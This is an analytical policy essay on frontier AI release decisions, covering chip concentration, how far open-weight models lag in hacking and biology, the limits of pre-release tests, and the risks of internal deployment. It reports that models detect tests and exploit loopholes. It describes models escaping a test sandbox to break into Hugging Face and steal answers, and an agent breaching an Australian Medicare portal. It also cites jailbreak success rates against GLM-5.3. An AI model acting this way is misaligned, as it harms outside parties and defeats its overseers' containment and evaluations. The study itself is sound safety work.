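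Even under a new statute, agencies would make rules slowly, and Mark and Scher worry that the usual procedures can't keep up with AI. Congress could write the deadlines and the standard of proof into the law and let an agency update the tests.

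## How concentrated dangerous capabilities are, and for how long

Whether it makes sense to hold back a model depends on how many others already have the same capabilities and how soon more will catch up. Who owns the world's AI chips, who uses them to build frontier models, and who has the most capable models are separate questions with quite different answers, though people often confuse them. Chip ownership is highly concentrated and has become more so, but the best closed models are only a few months ahead of models that anyone can download.

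### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling.

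Epoch AI's researchers derive these figures from chip sales, company accounts, analysts' estimates and their own study of large data centres. To add up different chips, they compare each chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second with that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The maximum speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance depends on the task.

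The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives no figure for rented capacity, which could matter more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count chips by location instead of owner and find that 72% of computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

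The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them to build frontier models. Four of the five companies are large cloud providers that rent out much of what they own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use.

### Who uses them for frontier models

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much each of the five was using at that date.

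| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate is well supported because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the researchers convert that capacity into a number of chips. They assume that OpenAI's mix of chips resembled what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, and divide the power by what each type of chip draws in its server. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, which is close to the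 power-based estimate.

The Anthropic estimate is less certain. It relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in the memo could explain the difference. Google DeepMind's capacity is hard to estimate because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and services such as advertising.

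The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The five developers' share of the world total depends on how long new chips take to install. If chips start work one quarter after sale, about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were in operation and they used 51%. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world total, but this is not certain.

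The world's remaining chips run recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models, smaller developers' language models and open-weight models. A new competitor with enough money could in principle rent some of that capacity, so the leading developers do not yet control access to computing power, the main input to frontier AI.

### Could two companies end up using most of it?

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if this continued. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a joint share of 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after t years it is

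20% × (4/3)^t.

Growing by a third each year from 20% at the end of 2025, the figure would reach 40% in about 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln(4/3)), in mid-2028, and 80% in about 4.8 years, in late 2030.

Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the two companies grew by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 4, doubling their share would take 4.5 years.

Money is the most likely obstacle to the leading developers' growth in computing power. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. As long as the leaders use a small share of the world's chips, they can grow by taking capacity from others. Once they use most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the world total. To keep quadrupling their computing power, they would then need worldwide spending to more than double every year, even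 allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Google and Meta could also limit competitors' growth by keeping more of their chips for their own models instead of renting them out.

### Chips don't settle who has the capability

Having many chips does not guarantee having the best model. SpaceXAI agreed this year to rent one of its large data centres to Anthropic. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first in October on Epoch AI's general index of model capability, three points ahead of Google.

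More importantly for release decisions, a company can match the frontier of a few months earlier with far fewer resources than it took to reach it. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. That would have paid for less than two and a half days of OpenAI's cloud computing, and it is far below the $500 million threshold for California's heavier duties. CAISI nevertheless judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026.

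A law aimed at the companies with the most chips or revenue would cover the developers that reach a dangerous capability first, but could miss the ones that make it available to everyone.

### How to measure a capability lag

A capability lag is the time between one group of models reaching a level of capability and another group reaching it. To estimate it, testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and measure the time between the two release dates.

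In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models at hacking. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was 131 days.

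The institute also tested GLM-5.2 on the simulated company network it had used for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. Since Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, the lag on this test was 204 days. AISI gives this result less weight than its short-task result because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

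The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed.

Even with perfect tests, the measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the day of measurement. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the model matched the general capability of Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops suddenly, so a single figure might reflect its highest or lowest point.

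These lags are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago closed models first reached the capabilities of today's open models, not how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to release it.

### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates use different models and tests. For general capability, Epoch AI averaged the lag of the best open models from January to May 2026, and CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, gives another estimate for hacking.

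| Source | Open models | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best at each time since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

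Much of the apparent renewed widening of the hacking gap between July and October probably comes from the dates used to measure it. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The best closed models passed that level between March, when GPT-5.4 scored 157, and April, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 165. That was six to seven months before Barry's analysis, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Measured to that release, the lag would be about two months shorter, which is close to AISI's lower figure.

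The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Developers can train on problems similar to those in a public benchmark, or accidentally on the problems themselves. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90% on a well-known public test of software engineering, but they scored 42% and 80% on a test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2, its model, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. The choice of tests may be one reason CAISI's estimate of the general lag is longer than Epoch AI's average. I would trust the private test more, though one test of one skill is limited evidence.

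A model can also be close to the frontier in general capability but well behind it in hacking. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. But NIST reported that when British and American officials ran it on AISI's simulated company network in July, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It scored 32.2% on a test of exploit writing, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

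All of these measurements are noisy. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 152 on Epoch AI's general index, with an interval from 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released the same week. Averaging over several models reduces the noise, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means little.

The difference in ability between the best models and open models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Lyptus Research, whose work appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*, measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months. Open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can manage tasks about half as long. If both figures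 hold and the best models can manage three-hour tasks while open models manage 1.5-hour tasks, then in another 5.7 months the lengths will be six hours and three hours.

The newest evidence suggests that the lag in hacking ability has stayed about the same. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), Moonshot's model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June with restricted access. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published its model's weights almost five months after Mythos 5's release.

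### The cost of using a capability

Once a capable open model exists, price is one of the few remaining barriers to using it, and it is low. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated attack on a company cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents, about 45 times less. These figures use advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

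Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that successful attacks on the newer networks cost about $42 each with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A skilled human would charge far more for a day's work. Breaking into a real company should cost more than $42 because its defenders respond to alarms, but price alone will deter few criminals.

Users still need hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. An attacker would have to rent or steal access to such chips, and a cloud provider might notice. This obstacle also tends to disappear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

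### Did the followers copy?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If followers depend on it, leading developers could lengthen their lead by restricting access to their models or detecting customers who collect outputs for this purpose. Such measures would do little to extend that lead if followers can manage without distillation.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable and of having access to Nvidia chips under American export controls. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of training, called distillation, could explain the model's uneven results. If Moonshot mostly collected Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, Kimi K3 would have learned those skills without learning to hack. This is plausible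 because Fable's safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity requests, so its answers would contain few exploits to learn from.

But uneven results are weak evidence of copying, since a developer that didn't train its model to hack might get the same pattern. The timing also makes it less likely that Fable 5 accounts for most of Kimi K3's ability. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot was already promoting Kimi K3 at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. This doesn't rule out the accusation, because a developer can add another model's outputs late in training.

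Later models are harder to explain as copies, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks within five months even though few people had access to Mythos 5. Moonshot's model could have learned general skills from public models and gained hacking ability along with them, much as Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained it along with its general skills. Either way, keeping a model's exploits from rivals did not stop them from reaching a similar level. Restrictions on distillation may slow followers down, but nobody has shown by how much.

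### Biology, chemistry and loss of control

AISI warns that its hacking results don't carry over to other capabilities, for which the evidence is much more limited. The broadest comparison comes from Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 leading developers in China, the United States and elsewhere. It combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index. Its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, show that the highest index value rose over the preceding year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

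A few models already did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Open models were broadly level with closed ones in the other areas but scored notably lower in biology, which suggests that biological capabilities were more concentrated in 2025. That may have changed by mid-2026, when SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biology tasks. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. Making a working pathogen also takes much more than a good written answer.

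In chemistry, by contrast, scores on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose slowly and varied little between models. Holding back one model would achieve little, because many others contain about as much of this knowledge. This is a reason to look for new practical abilities, such as guiding someone through a synthesis, rather than for more knowledge.

How far open models lag behind the leading company is mostly the wrong measure for loss of control, because the danger could first arise inside that company. A long lead would then give no protection. Concordia AI's index rose fastest for loss of control, but it relies on indirect signs such as honesty, on which only four models scored above 80 out of 100. The index can't be used to predict which developer is most likely to lose control of a model, or when.

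### What a few months allow

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of a lead in cyber capabilities from start to finish. Anthropic announced it in April, OpenAI came close with GPT-5.5 within weeks, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI and CAISI had also found it easy to get hacking help from the previous GLM model.

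The lead over open models therefore lasted a little over four months, or longer by a stricter standard, since GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview. Developers have a capability for some time before they announce it, so a government with early access could start preparing before the announcement.

In that time, the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is a substantial benefit, but the flaws still have to be fixed, and publishing a fix can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

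A lead of four to seven months is long enough to find many serious flaws and to repair software that updates itself, but too short for a hospital to replace old equipment. Anthropic's 135-day limit for maintainers could use up the whole lead. For hacking, the realistic scenario in the earlier cost-benefit calculation is therefore the one in which an open rival arrives within months.

The lag is also too short for lawmaking. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after the governor signed it, and that year alone is about twice as long as the lag. A legislature that waits for a dangerous capability to appear will probably finish its law after the capability has spread. But the same few developers have usually been first to each new capability, so a law already in force could apply to them each time before others catch up.

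## Whether tests before release can detect dangerous capabilities

A head start of a few months is useful only if someone notices that the new model is dangerous. Tests before release sometimes reveal this, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview's exploits. A model that completes a task has proved that it can do it, but one that fails may still have the ability if its testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

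### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest tests are question sets, in which the developer asks the model many questions about a subject such as virology and compares its score with that of human experts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) calls the knowledge in such questions "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A low score is therefore somewhat reassuring, unless the model refused to answer. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model could help anyone make a weapon. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but METR (2026) points out that this left it unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

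In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated server. Success is strong evidence that the model can do that task under those conditions, though real conditions may be harder. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a set of more realistic simulated networks. It reports that current systems often set off decoys and do much better on some runs than on others, and it concludes that the systems are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

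A model that fails an agent task in testing may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Ten straight failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, and an attacker can keep trying. Google DeepMind also says its suite of hacking tasks can't rule out significant help to human hackers, who might use the model for stages of an attack that the suite doesn't cover.

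Expert red-teaming can find dangers that nobody thought to write a test question about. Specialists test the model's knowledge rather than try to get past its filters. They work through an attack as a would-be attacker might and judge how useful the model's answers are. A correct and complete answer to a problem that usually stops attackers is solid evidence of a capability. The specialists' estimates of how much the model raises the likelihood of an attack are only informed opinion, and if they find nothing, they may have run out of time or picked the wrong scenario.

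The most direct evidence comes from controlled uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without the model. Because access is assigned at random, the model almost certainly caused any clear difference found in a large trial. A trial that finds no clear difference rules out only effects large enough for it to have detected, and only for the people, tasks and models it tested.

### A trial with 153 novices

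The largest public trial of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

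Four of the 77 novices with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because almost every participant failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

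Some other results suggest that the models helped a little. Among people with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

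Many readers took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and chats. In one task, participants chose DNA fragments from a list and then joined them. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished the task, which made the practical work look like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did (41%). Those 29 may have been more skilled than the rest, so 41% could overstate how well the others would have done. The models had often given bad advice, and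 newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial's result may already be out of date.

A study of computer-based tasks with some of the same models had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies' results are compatible because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. However, a developer that ran only one of these studies could misjudge its model's risks.

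### Why tests miss capabilities, and what helps

Testers often make too little effort to draw out what a model can do. At Britain's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used data from ten models, with five attempts at each of 71 tasks. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The performance of all ten models was still improving at that limit. On the institute's 32-step simulated company network, the performance of three of five models was still improving at 100 million tokens.

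The proposed remedy is to test with a much larger computing budget and report how performance changes as the budget grows. If performance levels off, more computing power probably wouldn't have helped, at least with the same tools. Larger budgets reveal hidden ability on some tests. On a hard mathematics benchmark, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 percentage points on average. On a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. On the hacking tasks, performance never leveled off, so even the larger budgets gave only a lower bound on the models' ability. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a developer that keeps its old budget may increasingly underestimate its new models.

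People can also fail to get the most out of a model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. There is little evidence that better training for participants solves this problem. Everyone in the laboratory trial took a four-hour course, and those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Testing the model alone as well is a useful check, at least for tasks on a computer.

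Saturation, when every new model scores near the maximum, is a simpler problem. Epoch AI found that it had happened to most public question sets on biological risk. Developers respond by writing harder tests, which works for a while. For example, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 could beat the hardest of the AI Security Institute's newer simulated networks. But METR says that models beat most new benchmarks within months. It estimates that two leading biology question sets cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so a large developer could afford to replace them regularly.

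Good trials also take longer than companies usually allow. According to METR, a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The laboratory trial took eight weeks to run, after a team of four had spent more than a year on the project. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. METR's post, by one of the trial's organisers, proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any launch, and using the results to check the faster tests. Most of the trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, so adding another model would be cheap.

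Only one trial on this scale has been run, so nobody knows whether running them regularly would make the faster tests more accurate. That trial did correct the expectations of experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. METR would rely on such trials only when a developer can reverse a release. If a trial after release shows that a model running on the developer's servers is dangerous, the developer can tighten its filters. An open-weight model would need the trial before release, because the developer can't take it back afterward.

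A model can also become more capable after its assessment, because outsiders build tools around it or the developer keeps training it. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise. But the newer version also completed the attack on industrial equipment, showing an ability that the first round of tests had not found.

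Retesting therefore works, but for an open-weight model it could come too late. Developers can also leave a margin for later improvement. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each capability level it considers critical. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, the company added safeguards and began testing more often. This shows that an alert can change what a developer does, but not that the margin is wide enough to cover what outsiders might build.

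Errors in test results are hardest to correct when a model detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that models also exploit loopholes in tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model might appear less capable or more cautious under test than it would be in use, and exploiting a loophole might inflate its score.

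Reading the records of a model's attempts can catch loopholes. Google DeepMind checked a sample of Deep Think's records and found no sign that any of the experiments were invalid. A developer can also measure the abilities a model would need to manipulate a test. Deep Think solved 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting without detection, so the company judged that the model couldn't seriously undermine human control. These results are reasonable evidence about a weak model, but the check is circular for a stronger one, because a model that could hide its abilities might also hide them on these challenges.

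The Frontier Model Forum suggests learning from how earlier models behave in actual use, and hopes that research into models' internal workings will make assessments more reliable. Both ideas are sensible, but the Forum presents them as promising directions and gives no results showing that they solve the problem.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose, with an invented figure, that 10% of new frontier models have some dangerous capability. Tests detect it 70% of the time, and wrongly flag 10% of the models that don't have it. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the tests catch 70 of them and miss 30. Of the 900 harmless models, 810 pass. The chance that a model which passed is dangerous is

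30 / (30 + 810) = 3.6%.

A model that passes is almost two-thirds less likely to be dangerous than an untested one, which is a useful reduction, but about one in 28 of the models that pass is still dangerous. That proportion depends on how many new models are dangerous to begin with. If half of them were, a quarter of those that passed would be dangerous. A regulator who expects a new model to be dangerous should therefore demand better tests before relying on a pass.

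A detection rate of 70% may be too high. The laboratory trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. At a 36% detection rate, passing would lower the risk only from 10% to 7.3%. Nobody knows the true detection rate for any company's full set of tests, because measuring it would require models already known to be dangerous.

Adding a second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such tests, each with a 70% detection rate, would miss 9 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 30, and the risk after passing both would fall to 1.2%. False alarms, however, would rise from 90 to 171. But if all 30 dangerous models that passed the first test did so because they recognised it as a test, they might well pass the second in the same way, and adding more tests with the same weakness might help little.

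### Releasing a model when the results are unclear

Anthropic's test results were unclear before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The second condition meant that Anthropic had to show the capability was absent before it could use weaker safeguards.

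Evidence on whether Claude helps people acquire biological weapons was mixed. In Anthropic's trials, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Outside graders scored the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Expert red-teamers saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but The Stack reports that both models also made "critical errors" that would have stopped many attackers. The trials also tested only written plans, which are much easier to produce than a weapon.

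Anthropic released Opus 4 under stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards included filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, only that "we can't rule it out". Anthropic said it might relax the safeguards if further tests cleared the model.

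Google DeepMind did much the same that August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company said it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. It based the alert mainly on the model's general capabilities and the judgement of 15 experts, eight of them from inside the company. The experts' estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed without the model varied, but they thought the model helped substantially more than searching the web with some stages. Google DeepMind released the model with filters, monitoring for misuse and the power to close accounts. It kept the details of its threat scenarios secret to prevent misuse, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the decision.

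Both companies were right to treat an unclear result as a reason for safeguards, although filters sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says the company was co-sponsoring the laboratory trial. The trial included Opus 4 and found no significant uplift, but its interval was far too wide to show that the safeguards had been unnecessary. Developers of open-weight models don't have the middle option of releasing a model behind such filters.

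Another developer later drew a bolder conclusion from weaker evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether a new model, Beam, would help novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 does. The difference was not statistically significant. Citing the small sample and an outlier, the report concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Both are reasons to doubt the conclusion, and comparing two models can't show whether both of them help. The trial was only one input to the developer's risk assessment, so the overall judgement may still be sound. But under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, this trial alone would not have been enough to avoid stronger safeguards.

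## Whether release is the right moment to assess

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a company can test a model thoroughly before release and still test it too late. Manufacturers test cars and toys before selling them because most of the danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can hurt people who have never used it while it is still inside the company that built it. The opposite complaint is that release is too early, because nobody can yet know how dangerous the model is. Events in 2026 gave some support to both complaints.

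### How an unreleased model can do harm

METR's post describes how a model could cause harm before release. A thief could copy the weights, employees could misuse a model that the public doesn't know exists, or an AI agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Staff have often used a model for months before its release, and a test just before release can't prevent harm during that time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the model was still in training.

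The version that staff use can also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that the staff version may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems, and that staff may use it to build its successors. They worry most about a model that hides its real aims while it automates AI research. They also expect companies to keep some of their best models entirely for themselves, and an assessment required only before release would never cover those models.

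But most legal duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are a partial exception, and the British committee of MPs wants more control over internal use. Outside scrutiny of internal use is also weaker, since customers and journalists can't complain about a product they have never seen.

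In early 2025 there was little evidence for this argument. METR gave reasons to expect harm from unreleased models but no actual cases. By the end of 2026 there were several such cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. The test environment was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke in and took the answers.

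OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. If so, this was a mild version of METR's third danger, because the models were cheating at an assigned task and had no larger plan. But they still carried out a real intrusion, which Hugging Face's own staff had detected and stopped before the two companies' teams made contact.

A release assessment would have been little help. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to early July, when outside partners were already using Sol. OpenAI had therefore already assessed Sol, but in a version with its safeguards on. It had also judged Sol to be below its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. The attack doesn't prove that judgement wrong, because the more capable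 prototype also took part and OpenAI hasn't said which model did what.

Holding the test earlier wouldn't have prevented the attack either, since the attack began during the test. Someone needed to check the containment before the test started and to watch the models while it ran.

Afterwards OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and tightened its infrastructure controls, which it said would slow its research. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

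### The Medicare breach

The attack on Hugging Face happened in a test that asked models to hack, but an earlier breach began when OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to research spending on medicine. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and took both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal held non-sensitive information and that there was no evidence the agent had accessed personal data.

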